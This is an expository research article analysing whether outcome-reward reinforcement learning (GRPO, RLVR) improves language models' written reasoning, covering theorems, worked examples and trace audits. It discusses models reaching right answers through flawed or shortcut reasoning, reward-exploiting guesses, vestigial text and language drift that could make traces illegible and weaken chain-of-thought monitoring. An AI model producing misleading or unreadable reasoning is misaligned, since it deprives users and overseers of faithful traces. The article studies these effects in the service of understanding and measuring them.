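# How training on final-answer rewards affects the quality of written reasoning steps in language models

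## What is rewarded, and what makes a reasoning step good

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before giving a short final answer to, say, a mathematics problem, many current models write out their reasoning. This reasoning, called the trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens. Developers improve these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program makes the attempts that scored well more likely to recur. In a widely used form of this training, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training does not reward the trace itself, so any change in its quality is a by-product.

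Written reasoning steps matter in practice because users read them to decide whether to trust an answer and to find mistakes. Developers also read them, or have another model read them, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that this kind of monitoring is fragile and that a change in training rewards could end it.

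Most evaluations of a reasoning trace judge its individual steps, but the boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Some researchers split the trace at sentences, some split it at blank lines, and others ask a language model to split it, according to Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. The share of faulty steps in a trace therefore depends partly on how finely the trace is divided.

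### What earns the reward

The base model is the model before the training under study. In some experiments it is a raw model, trained only to continue text from web pages and books. In others it has already had further training. For example, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

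Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. If the examples contain reasoning, the model learns to reproduce it token by token, so the steps are part of the target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating examples, and each response receives a numerical reward indicating which are better.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or test result is correct. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for training that replaces a learned reward model with a verification function. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of a model asked to add up all the primes below 20. The model puts its answer in a box, a text search extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77, however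 the model got there. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests and typically gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

The best-known model trained in this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model was also rewarded for placing its reasoning between the required tags, but not for the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The steps of a proof are the answer, so grading the answer would have required judging the reasoning.

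A process reward, by contrast, rewards the quality of individual steps. Bista (2026) describes the simplest form in *Reinforcement Learning*, where each step gets a score and the reward for the trace is the sum. The scores can come from human labels or from a process reward model, a second model trained to grade steps. Process rewards are meant to ease credit assignment, the problem of identifying which tokens in a response made the difference to the outcome. An outcome reward gives only one number for a response of perhaps several hundred tokens.

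### One GRPO update, worked through

The clearest example of how that single number reaches the tokens is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In an invented problem, a bus sets out with 30 passengers. At the first stop, 10 get off and 4 get on. At the second, 4 get off and 10 get on. How many are on board afterwards?

The model writes a group of responses to this problem, say eight. (DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero.) A program extracts the eight final answers and compares each with the correct answer, 30. If three match, those three responses get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0.

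The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it leaves +0.625 for each right response and −0.375 for each wrong one. The algorithm then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards with k correct responses out of G is √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) centres on this quantity. In this group, the standard deviation is √15/8, or about 0.484, so each right response gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

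That figure is the response's advantage, and every token in the response receives the same one. Training adjusts the model to make each token of a right response more probable, with weight 1.29, and each token of a wrong response less probable, with weight 0.77. The original version also divides by the response's length, so tokens in longer responses get a weaker push, but the weights within a response stay equal. Another part of the formula limits how far a single update can move the model, and a third penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but neither depends on whether a step is correct.

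One of the three right responses contains the sound derivation: 30 − 10 + 4 = 24, then 24 − 4 + 10 = 30. Another is shown below.

> The bus starts with 30 people. Ten get off at the first stop, so it drives on with 20. Ten get on at the second stop, so it drives on with 30. Answer: 30.

The bus leaves the first stop with 24 people. This trace leaves out the four who got on and the four who got off, and the two omissions cancel out. The whole trace still gets +1.29, including the false sentence. A response that correctly reaches 24 but gets the last sum wrong receives −0.77 on every token, including the correct ones.

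*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) checked this pattern on actual model output, using human raters and arithmetic checkers to grade the intermediate steps. Lucky guesses received rewards comparable to those of good solutions, and near misses received little more than thoroughly bad ones.

The size of a response's advantage depends on the rest of the group. If only one response in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a lucky guess is rewarded most on problems the model seldom solves. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick found that this happened in 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a large collection of problems with recorded solve rates. Popular variants of GRPO change this part of the procedure. Dr. GRPO skips the division, which would leave +0.625 and −0.375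 in the bus example, and DAPO discards the groups whose advantages are all zero. These variants still give the two bus derivations equal credit.

Outcome rewards could still improve reasoning over many thousands of updates, because a sound derivation reaches the right answer more reliably than a careless one and is therefore rewarded more often.

### Five properties of a trace

"Better reasoning" can mean several things, and a trace can have some of them without the others.

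A step has *validity* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A trace is valid if all its steps are valid and together they establish the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same standard, requiring a correct trace to be "logically accurate and complete". The bus trace fails this standard. Read strictly, the standard also excludes a trace in which the model makes an error, notices it and recovers, although many readers would call that good reasoning. Graders have to decide whether an abandoned mistake makes a trace invalid, and two studies that decide differently will report different rates of invalid reasoning on the same text.

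*Coherence* is the absence of visible errors, contradictions or gaps between neighbouring steps. It is weaker than validity. The bus trace is coherent in this sense, since 30 less 10 is 20 and 20 plus 10 is 30, and its error is visible only when the trace is compared with the problem. Papers define the term differently. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, treat coherence as something validity implies and measure it by counting certain types of error. One type is ignoring given information, so their grader might well have caught the error in the bus trace. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if earlier steps supply whatever it relies on. On their definition, a step can be valid but incoherent if it relies on a premise that the reader could work out but the trace never states.

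*Legibility* is how well a reader other than the model, human or machine, can follow a trace. The bus trace is perfectly legible. Emmons and colleagues separate legibility from correctness, and their grading scale gives full marks to confused reasoning if a person can follow it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also require reasoning to be "clear and easy to check". They measure this by how accurately people under time pressure can tell right solutions from wrong ones. A readable trace with a well-hidden mistake would score well on the scale of Emmons and colleagues but badly on this test.

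*Causal importance* is how much the model's answer depends on the trace it wrote. Readers can't judge this from the text alone. Yu and colleagues estimate it by cutting the trace off after each token in turn, forcing the model to answer immediately, and measuring how much the probability of its eventual answer differs from the probability after the full trace. The score is the average of these differences over all the cuts. If the model is as sure of 30 after three words of the bus trace as it is at the end, the score is close to zero, which means the answer barely depended on the trace.

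A trace is *sufficient* if an outside reader can recover the answer from it alone. To test this, Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the second model gives the same answer both times. The bus trace should pass, since a reader who sees 20 people on board and ten more getting on will say 30. Yu and colleagues point out that the test is permissive. A trace can pass with steps missing or, like the bus trace, with a false step.

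Written reasoning can be sufficient without being causally important, as when a model settles on its answer immediately and then writes a derivation that anyone could check. A model may also depend heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to use, which makes them causally important but not sufficient. Even sufficient reasoning can be illegible to the user. Emmons and colleagues grade coverage, which is closely related to sufficiency, and a trace in a language the user cannot read can get full marks for coverage and none for legibility.

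### Why better accuracy does not settle the matter

Training with outcome rewards usually raises the share of correct answers, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The same gain in accuracy can come from deriving more answers soundly, finding more shortcuts, or getting better at answering without using the trace at all.

Correct answers from faulty traces are common. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, found that 49.5 percent of traces with at least one unfaithful step still arrived at the correct answer. In some, the model relied on memorized knowledge that happened to match the expected answer. In others, it made a mistake and then corrected it, which is a much smaller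 fault.

Whether training appears to improve or worsen trace quality can depend on which traces are counted. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems before and after training. Before training, it gets 40 right, 30 of them with valid traces. After training, it gets 70 right, 49 of them with valid traces. The share of valid traces rises from 30 to 49 percent among all traces but falls from 75 to 70 percent among those with right answers.

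There are decent reasons both for grading only traces with correct answers and for grading all traces. Emmons and colleagues grade only traces with correct answers because a hard problem can confuse a model, and they do not want to mistake a lack of ability for a lack of openness. Samineni and colleagues also assess coherence only where the answer is correct. However, the traces graded before and after training then cover different problems. Those the model solves only after training are probably harder, and harder problems leave more room for bad steps. Grading all traces avoids this, but much of any gain in validity may then just reflect the gain in accuracy, since a valid trace by definition ends in a correct answer. Figures for trace quality are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which traces they counted.

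### Three kinds of comparison

Most of the evidence compares a model before and after training. Wen and colleagues, for instance, grade the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR against those of its base model. This holds the model's size and origin fixed, but training changes more than the reasoning. A base model may do badly partly because it does not know the expected format, and Samineni and colleagues count a missing answer box as an error in itself. Traces also tend to get longer, as R1-Zero's did steadily during training, and a longer trace has more steps that could be wrong. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being valid, about 90 percent of ten-step traces are valid throughout, but only about 37 percent of hundred-step traces are. Some of what appears during training may also have been learned earlier. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model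 had seen a great deal of reasoning text, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Other experiments start from the same model and compare outcome rewards with a different training method. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares outcome rewards, process rewards and mixtures of the two, using a very small model and grade-school mathematics. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this design can isolate the effect of the reward, though differences in accuracy and trace length between the finished models can still confound the results. If the other method is SFT, the model also learns the style and standards of whoever wrote the example traces. If it is a process reward, the result depends on the grader. Bista warns that a process reward model may favour steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, and a model trained against it can learn to sound correct while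 becoming less reliable. An evaluation that uses a similar grader could then score the less reliable model as improved.

Finally, researchers compare one released model with another. This is the only way to study the largest systems from outside the companies that build them, but it provides the weakest evidence about cause, because the models differ in size, data and most of their training. Even a single model can go through several kinds of training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on traces that people and then a language model had rewritten in a more conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, then more SFT, then more reinforcement learning, partly with reward models of human preference. If R1's traces read better or worse than another model's, any of those stages could be responsible.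 Researchers also need the raw traces, so they cannot include a model whose developer publishes only a summary of its reasoning. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues could grade only models whose internal reasoning was open to them.

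## What theory predicts about steps that are never rewarded directly

Outcome rewards should favour valid steps if those steps lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. If they don't, or if the wording of a step makes no difference to the answer, training could leave the steps unchanged or make them worse. Several recent theorems make these conditions precise, though each applies to a simplified version of the training.

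### When valid traces succeed more often

Wen and colleagues prove a theorem about GRPO. They sort the traces a model writes for one problem into correct ones, which are roughly the valid ones, and incorrect ones. A correct trace leads to the right answer with probability α, and an incorrect trace does so with probability β. The theorem assumes that α is larger than β, that some responses succeed while others fail, and that the group of responses is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

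Let p be the share of correct traces. The average reward in the group is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. A correct trace earns α on average, which is (1 − p)(α − β) above the group mean. An incorrect trace earns β on average, which is p(α − β) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

- correct trace: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- incorrect trace: −p(α − β)/σ

Because each reward is 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). When α exceeds β, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect traces a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO raises p.

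Suppose 30 percent of a model's reasoning traces for a problem are correct, and 90 percent of these end in the right answer, compared with 20 percent of the incorrect traces. The group mean is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49, so correct traces have an average advantage of about +1.00 and incorrect ones about −0.43. Training favours correct reasoning, as the theorem implies, but about 34 percent of the rewarded responses (14 of every 41) contain flawed reasoning.

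The result holds only if α is larger than β. For example, the wording of some multiple-choice questions tends to give the answer away. If working through a long calculation gets 60 percent of them right and guessing from the wording gets 80 percent right, then α = 0.6 and β = 0.8. With p still 0.3, the expected advantages are about −0.32 for the calculation and +0.14 for the guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may have picked up biases that are wrong but happen to produce right answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce them. They suggest that human feedback or learning from another model's responses might help.

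The theorem's proof ends by stating that p increases monotonically, meaning that it never falls during training, but this doesn't follow from the signs of the average advantages. In this example, if a correct trace has to be accurate and complete, it should nearly always end in the right answer, which puts α close to 1. The 40 percent of calculations that go wrong then count as incorrect traces. Correct traces make up 18 percent of the total and have an average advantage of +0.59, so the theorem seems to predict that their share will grow. But a model starts a calculation before it is clear whether the calculation will succeed. Attempts at calculating, good and bad together, average −0.32, so training makes the model less likely to begin one. The share of correct traces therefore falls unless the model's calculations become more accurate quickly enough to compensate.

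### Whether flawed successes die out

In discussing the theorem, Wen and colleagues also claim that α rises and β falls during training, which would widen the gap between them and speed up the improvement. They don't prove this, and the advantages suggest that β should rise. In the 30 percent example, an incorrect trace gets an advantage of +1.20 if its answer is right and −0.83 if its answer is wrong, so training favours incorrect traces that reach the right answer over those that don't.

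In the simplest case, training multiplies the probability of every rewarded trace by the same factor and lowers the probability of the rest. Accuracy would rise from 41 percent towards 100 percent, and the share of correct traces from 30 percent to 66 percent. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning would stay at 34 percent.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this in *FAPO*. They trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a variant of GRPO and used a larger model to check the traces that reached right answers for invalid steps. Accuracy rose steadily, while the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 percent. Valid traces must have become more common overall, as the theorem predicts, but flawed traces that reached right answers became more common at about the same rate.

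That flat average could hide some improvement. When Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, right answers with flawed reasoning were most common on the problems it seldom solved. As training lets the model solve harder problems, its flawed solutions to them could offset cleaner reasoning on the easier ones. However, Wen and colleagues report that the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose during their training run. Their theorem concerns the training problems, and they note that it gives no guarantee about reasoning on new ones.

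### The value of a single step

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses how training affects each step of a trace, rather than treating the whole trace as correct or incorrect. In the paper's simplified language model, a trace has a fixed number of steps, S. At each step the model picks one skill from a fixed set, and that skill produces the next token. In long addition, for example, a skill might add two digits. The model has all the skills from the start, and training changes only how often it picks each one at each position. Training uses only attempts whose final output passes the check.

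The central quantity is the task-advantage ratio, ρ. It is the probability that an attempt passes if the model picks a given skill at a given step, divided by the probability that it passes if the model picks something else there. If attempts pass 60 percent of the time with the skill and 40 percent without it, ρ is 1.5.

Barzilai and colleagues derive the exact expected effect of one update. The change in the skill's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to

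P(skill | pass) × (1 − P(skill)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors affect only the size of the change. Training promotes the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. The formula does not include validity, so training promotes a valid step only if the step makes passing more likely, given how the model currently handles the other steps.

This leads to a guarantee. Suppose that at every step the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + m, for some fixed margin m above zero, and every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must remain true for every version of the model that picks the correct skills at least as often as the base model does. Then, with suitable settings, training makes the model pick the correct skill almost every time at every step. The number of updates required is at most about

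C(1 + 1/m) × S² × log(S/k)/k²,

where C is a constant and k is the smaller of two numbers: the failure rate one is willing to accept, and the base model's lowest probability of picking the correct skill at any step. The bound grows with the square of the trace's length, which is manageable. It grows quickly if the base model hardly ever takes one of the correct steps.

The margin can be extremely small. In a parity problem, the input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits in some hidden subset. At each step the model either includes a bit or skips it. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. For a base model that chooses at random, the margin m is 1/2^(d−1), which is 1 in 512 for ten bits and about 1 in 537 million for thirty.

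Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are easier to learn than this, because partly correct reasoning often still leads to the right answer. They model such problems by assuming that each wrong step multiplies the chance of a correct final answer by a factor λ. The ratio for the correct skill is then 1/λ, however long the trace is. If a wrong step halves the chance of success, the ratio is 2 and learning is fast. If the model recovers from the mistake 95 percent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.05. So the better a model is at recovering from an invalid step, the less training pushes it to stop writing that step.

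### How a poor base model learns the wrong steps

The guarantee can fail even on a trivial problem. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The check accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. So writing 1 twice is the correct method, and writing 2 twice is a shortcut that works half the time.

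Suppose the model writes a 1 with probability p at each step. An attempt that starts with 1 passes if the second digit is also 1, which has probability p. An attempt that starts with 2 passes with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must be 2 and the prompt must be 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 only if p is above one third.

A base model that starts at 40 percent has a ratio of 1.33, and training takes it to perfect accuracy. One that starts at 25 percent has a ratio of 0.67 and ends up writing 2 every time. Its accuracy rises from 34 percent to 50 percent and stays there, even though its probability of using the correct method falls from 6 percent to zero.

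The model's overall accuracy, p² + (1 − p)²/2, is lowest at p = 1/3, so training that increases accuracy moves p away from one third in whichever direction it started. The exact threshold depends on how heavily training weights the prompt 2, which the weaker model seldom answers correctly. GRPO gives that prompt more weight because it divides by each group's standard deviation, and with very large groups the threshold drops to one quarter. If training retried each prompt until an attempt passed and counted all prompts equally, the model would learn the correct method from any starting point. Barzilai and colleagues describe retrying each prompt, but their proof pools all the passing attempts, which leaves the harder prompt underrepresented. The failure occurs under ordinary reward maximization, but it depends more on the details of training than their description suggests.

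The choice of training problems matters too. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the input lists the links of two separate chains in an arbitrary order and gives a starting point. The model has to find the end of the chain that contains that point. It can follow the links directly to the end, or it can move back and forth along the chain for any number of steps first. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that both methods can earn almost the full reward.

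Even so, they prove that outcome rewards train a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to follow the chain directly. During training, each extra move risks a jump to an unrelated point, after which the model is as likely to finish at the wrong end as at the right one, so wandering lowers its average reward. The proof requires a base model that already moves forwards somewhat more often than backwards, and a fixed share of easy problems that start only a few links from the end. If every problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

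Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on puzzles made of linked arithmetic equations. Training on a mixture of difficulties gave 96.2 percent accuracy on the hardest puzzles, compared with 52.9 percent after training on the hardest puzzles alone. On a simpler version of the task, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model followed the expected procedure of tracing the dependencies back and then calculating forwards. Outcome rewards can evidently produce orderly steps when success depends on them, the base model already has some ability at the task, and the training problems include easy ones.

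### Text that makes no difference

If a step has no effect on success, its ratio is exactly 1 and the expected update is zero, so training neither promotes nor removes it. An informal argument about vestigial reasoning uses the same idea. The term compares useless text in a trace to organs that have lost their function but remain in the body.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training makes a pointless sentence more likely when the response succeeds and less likely when it fails. Over many responses these effects roughly cancel out, so the sentence remains about as likely as before.

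Training can also reinforce a sentence that accompanies success without contributing to it. Suppose a model is rewarded for approving loan applicants with negative incomes but is never told this rule. In traces that discuss income, the model will mostly recommend rejecting these applicants, which is sensible but loses the reward. Traces that discuss job history leave the decision more open and earn the reward more often, so training makes them more common, although job history has nothing to do with the rule. Later the model may learn to apply the rule internally when it answers. Its remarks about job history then no longer affect the reward, and they can remain in its traces indefinitely.

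With a length penalty, useless text would lower the reward. The reward would then depend on the trace as well as the answer, and the model might compress its useful reasoning too.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) complicates the claim that credit spreads evenly over the response. When several responses in a group begin with the same words, the shared opening receives the combined update from all of them. In the earlier bus problem, three of the eight responses were right. If four of the eight share an opening and two of those four are right, the opening gets an average advantage of (0.5 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +0.26. GRPO in effect scores the opening by how often it leads to success, as a process reward model might. Such overlaps are very common in practice.

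This makes the credit more precise, but the credit is still for reaching the right answer. A false opening that often leads to right answers gets a positive score, and an opening that makes no difference gets an average score of about zero.

### Whether the wording must drift

Useless text can survive because the reward does not depend on it. For the same reason, the wording of useful text can change, as long as the model can still use it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) try to determine how far such changes can go. They imagine a fixed distribution over the traces and answers that people would write for each prompt, and define language drift as the average KL divergence from this human distribution to the model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Drift is zero if the two distributions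 match and infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a person might write.

Their first theorem states that an outcome reward sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Gradually blending the base model into this one never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. The theorem's definition of RLVR training includes any sequence of models along which the expected reward never falls. The theorem therefore shows that a rising reward is compatible with gibberish, but it gives no reason to expect GRPO to produce it. It also leaves out GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model.

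The second theorem puts a finite limit on how far SFT can move a model from human language. The proof assumes that the model's average error on the example traces never increases, so the model must keep giving reasonable probability to those traces, which are a fixed distance from human language. The limit can still be very large, because it depends on how much less likely any given text is in the training examples than in human writing. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run could drift further than a particular RLVR run on the same task.

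The third theorem, which has the most worrying interpretation, is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers cannot prevent drift without giving up some performance. If this applied to the readability of traces, keeping them readable would always reduce accuracy.

However, the definition of drift covers traces and answers together, so drift can grow even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people who write a certain derivation go on to give the right answer 90 percent of the time. A model that writes the same derivations and answers in the same proportions has zero drift. If its derivations stay the same but it gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, its drift is about 0.14. Drift rises to about 0.60 at 99.99 percent and is infinite at 100 percent.

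Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. If drift were defined over the traces alone, the theorem would fail, because a model could write traces exactly as people do and then give the best answer as reliably as one likes, with no drift. The first theorem would still hold, because in its proof the traces themselves become increasingly strange.

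They reply that if a model writes the usual human reasoning for a problem that people usually get wrong, but gives the right answer, it must be using the words with a different meaning. There are at least two other possibilities. The model may have worked out the answer without relying on the trace, in which case the words keep their usual meaning but have little effect on the answer. Or it may write the rare derivations that a good human solver would write. These would count as drift because most people don't write them, but they would be valid and readable. The theorem does not establish that a model has to become less legible to become more accurate.

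Sullivan and Koller also hypothesize that drift arises mainly on novel tasks. If a base model already solves a problem some of the time, training can make the successful behaviour more frequent without changing its language. If the model can't solve the problem, training has to find new behaviour, which may come with unusual language. Sullivan and Koller's experiments on trace legibility bear on this hypothesis and on the contrast between SFT and RLVR, but not on the third theorem.

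### What an experiment could refute

Wen and colleagues' theorem can be tested on individual problems. Before training, researchers could sample many traces for each problem, grade them, and estimate α, the chance that a valid trace reaches the right answer, and β, the chance that a flawed one does. The theorem predicts that training will raise the share of valid traces where α is higher than β and lower it where β is higher. If changes in validity were unrelated to the gap between α and β, the theorem would be a poor guide to real training, even if average validity rose. The stronger claim, that the gap widens, also predicts that flawed traces will make up a shrinking share of those that reach the right answer on each problem. If that share stayed flat on problems the model could already solve, that would count against the stronger claim.

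Researchers could test the task-advantage ratio more directly by stopping a trace just before a chosen step, continuing it many times with and without that step, and comparing the success rates. Steps with ratios above 1 should become more common in the next stretch of training, whether or not they are valid. If valid steps with ratios below 1 regularly became more common too, that would be evidence against the theory. The theory also predicts that if one copy of a base model is fine-tuned to use the correct method slightly more often than the threshold, and another slightly less often, the two should end up with different methods after identical training.

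Researchers can test whether reasoning is vestigial by deleting the supposedly useless sentences from a trained model's traces. If accuracy falls, those sentences were helping the model reach correct answers.

No training run could refute Sullivan and Koller's first theorem, since it only describes what can happen as reward rises. But substantial drift on problems that the base model already solved reliably would count against their hypothesis about novel tasks. To test the claim that keeping traces legible lowers accuracy, researchers could limit how far the traces move from human language while leaving the answers unconstrained. If accuracy on hard problems then matched that of an unrestricted run, the third theorem would still hold mathematically, but it would give developers no reason to accept unreadable traces.

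## Audits of mathematical steps before and after training

The most direct way to find out whether outcome rewards improve reasoning is to grade a model's reasoning traces from before and after training. These audits usually use mathematics because a program can check the final answers. The traces are long and hard to follow, so people can grade only a few of them. A model judge, which is a language model that checks another model's steps for mistakes, does nearly all the grading. The quality of the results therefore depends on how well the judge can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning.

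### Counting only approved reasoning

The best-known audit grew out of a dispute about whether RLVR lets models solve new problems. A trained model usually does better on a single attempt, but the base model may solve more problems when each model gets hundreds of attempts per problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this pattern pass@k inversion. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky guesses. Their hardest test problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Making 1,024 random guesses per problem would produce the right answer on about 64 percent of such problems.

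The standard measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample G responses and count the number C with right answers. Then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K).

The fraction is the chance that K responses drawn from the G are all wrong. Wen and colleagues' alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but replaces C with D, the number of responses with both a right answer and a trace the judge approves. Both measures are averages over all problems in a test.

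Suppose a base model and a trained model each write ten responses to a problem. The base model gets four right, one with an approved trace, and the trained model gets eight right, six with approved traces.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CoT-Pass@1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| CoT-Pass@5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With five attempts, the models are almost level on right answers, but the base model is far behind on right answers with approved reasoning.

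### Results on competition problems

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using outcome rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size of the other two, to grade each reasoning trace three times. They prompted it to go through the solution step by step, list any omissions and any errors of calculation, logic or concept, and finish with a yes or no. They report results under three rules, which require at least one approval, a majority or all three.

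On plain Pass@K, the base model overtook the trained model as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, with a wider gap on the 2025 problems. Its lead was much smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 sets, because the base model could solve those problems with approved reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, and the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

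RLVR also produced no clear large-K gap on AIME, by either measure, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. It did make the model more accurate on single attempts. Wen and colleagues suspect that imitation had already taught the model most of what outcome rewards could add in mathematics.

The base model reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the task is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one had been. The base model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. On an AIME 2025 problem, the model listed four areas that add up to about 522 but gave their total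 as 588, the correct answer. The judge rejected both traces, though for the second it cited errors in the areas.

The judge sometimes rejects a trace for missing justification, even when the model didn't reach its answer by luck. For a MATH-500 problem about the maximum of an expression, the base model tried one sensible point, got 1/4 and declared it the maximum. The answer is correct, but the trace doesn't show that other points give smaller values, so the judge rejected it as incomplete. CoT-Pass@K therefore counts both false reasoning and missing justification as failures, and training could raise the score just by making a model write out more of its work.

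Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, mainly on problems where the base model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected the reasoning behind all of them. They agreed with the judge about the critical errors it had found. This helps rule out the possibility that the judge wrongly rejected the base model's reasoning, but does much less to show whether it wrongly approved the trained model's, because the check focused on rejected traces.

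### The share of approved traces during training

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement appeared. Their run reached about 44 percent accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 50 percent or more in the original. For each training problem, they tracked the share of responses with correct answers and, among those, the share with approved reasoning traces.

The second share began rising almost immediately, as their theorem predicts, and CoT-Pass@1 on AIME 2024 had risen noticeably within 20 training steps (320 updates to the model's weights). The traces improved more slowly than the answers. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the traces. After 400 steps, the median share of approved traces was only about 70 percent on problems the model had almost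 completely mastered. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right, so the outcome reward can do little to fix the remaining flaws.

The curves are less informative for harder problems, which Wen and colleagues define as those the base model never solved in 64 attempts. The model gives hardly any right answers to these at the start of training, so there is almost no baseline against which to compare later shares of approved traces.

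In Wen and colleagues' run, the share of flawed traces on mastered problems fell from a higher level to near the 30 percent that Ding and colleagues found throughout training. The two teams used different models and judges, so the similar end points may be a coincidence.

In a later experiment, the share of right answers with approved reasoning fell during training. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with rewards for right answers only. They graded its traces on hard problems with a calibrated judge and cross-checked the verdicts with a second one. Between steps 40 and 100, single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.36 to 13.79 percent, but CoT-Pass@1 rose only from 9.01 to 9.57 percent. The approved share therefore fell from about 79 to 69 percent, and less than a quarter of the net gain in accuracy came with approved reasoning. These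 are small changes on hard problems, and they leave out the first 40 steps, when an early improvement would show up.

Lin and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about early improvements. They used a prompt that suppresses the model's usual thinking and, without using correct answers or rewards, found the direction in which changing its weights most affected its outputs. Shifting the weights in that direction, by an amount taken from a trained checkpoint, raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13.77 percentage points and made responses 4.2 times as long. A large part of the early gain therefore came from habits the model already had. An early rise in approved traces could have a similar cause, if the model starts writing out work it could already do. That would still help the reader, but it would not mean that training had taught the model to reason more soundly.

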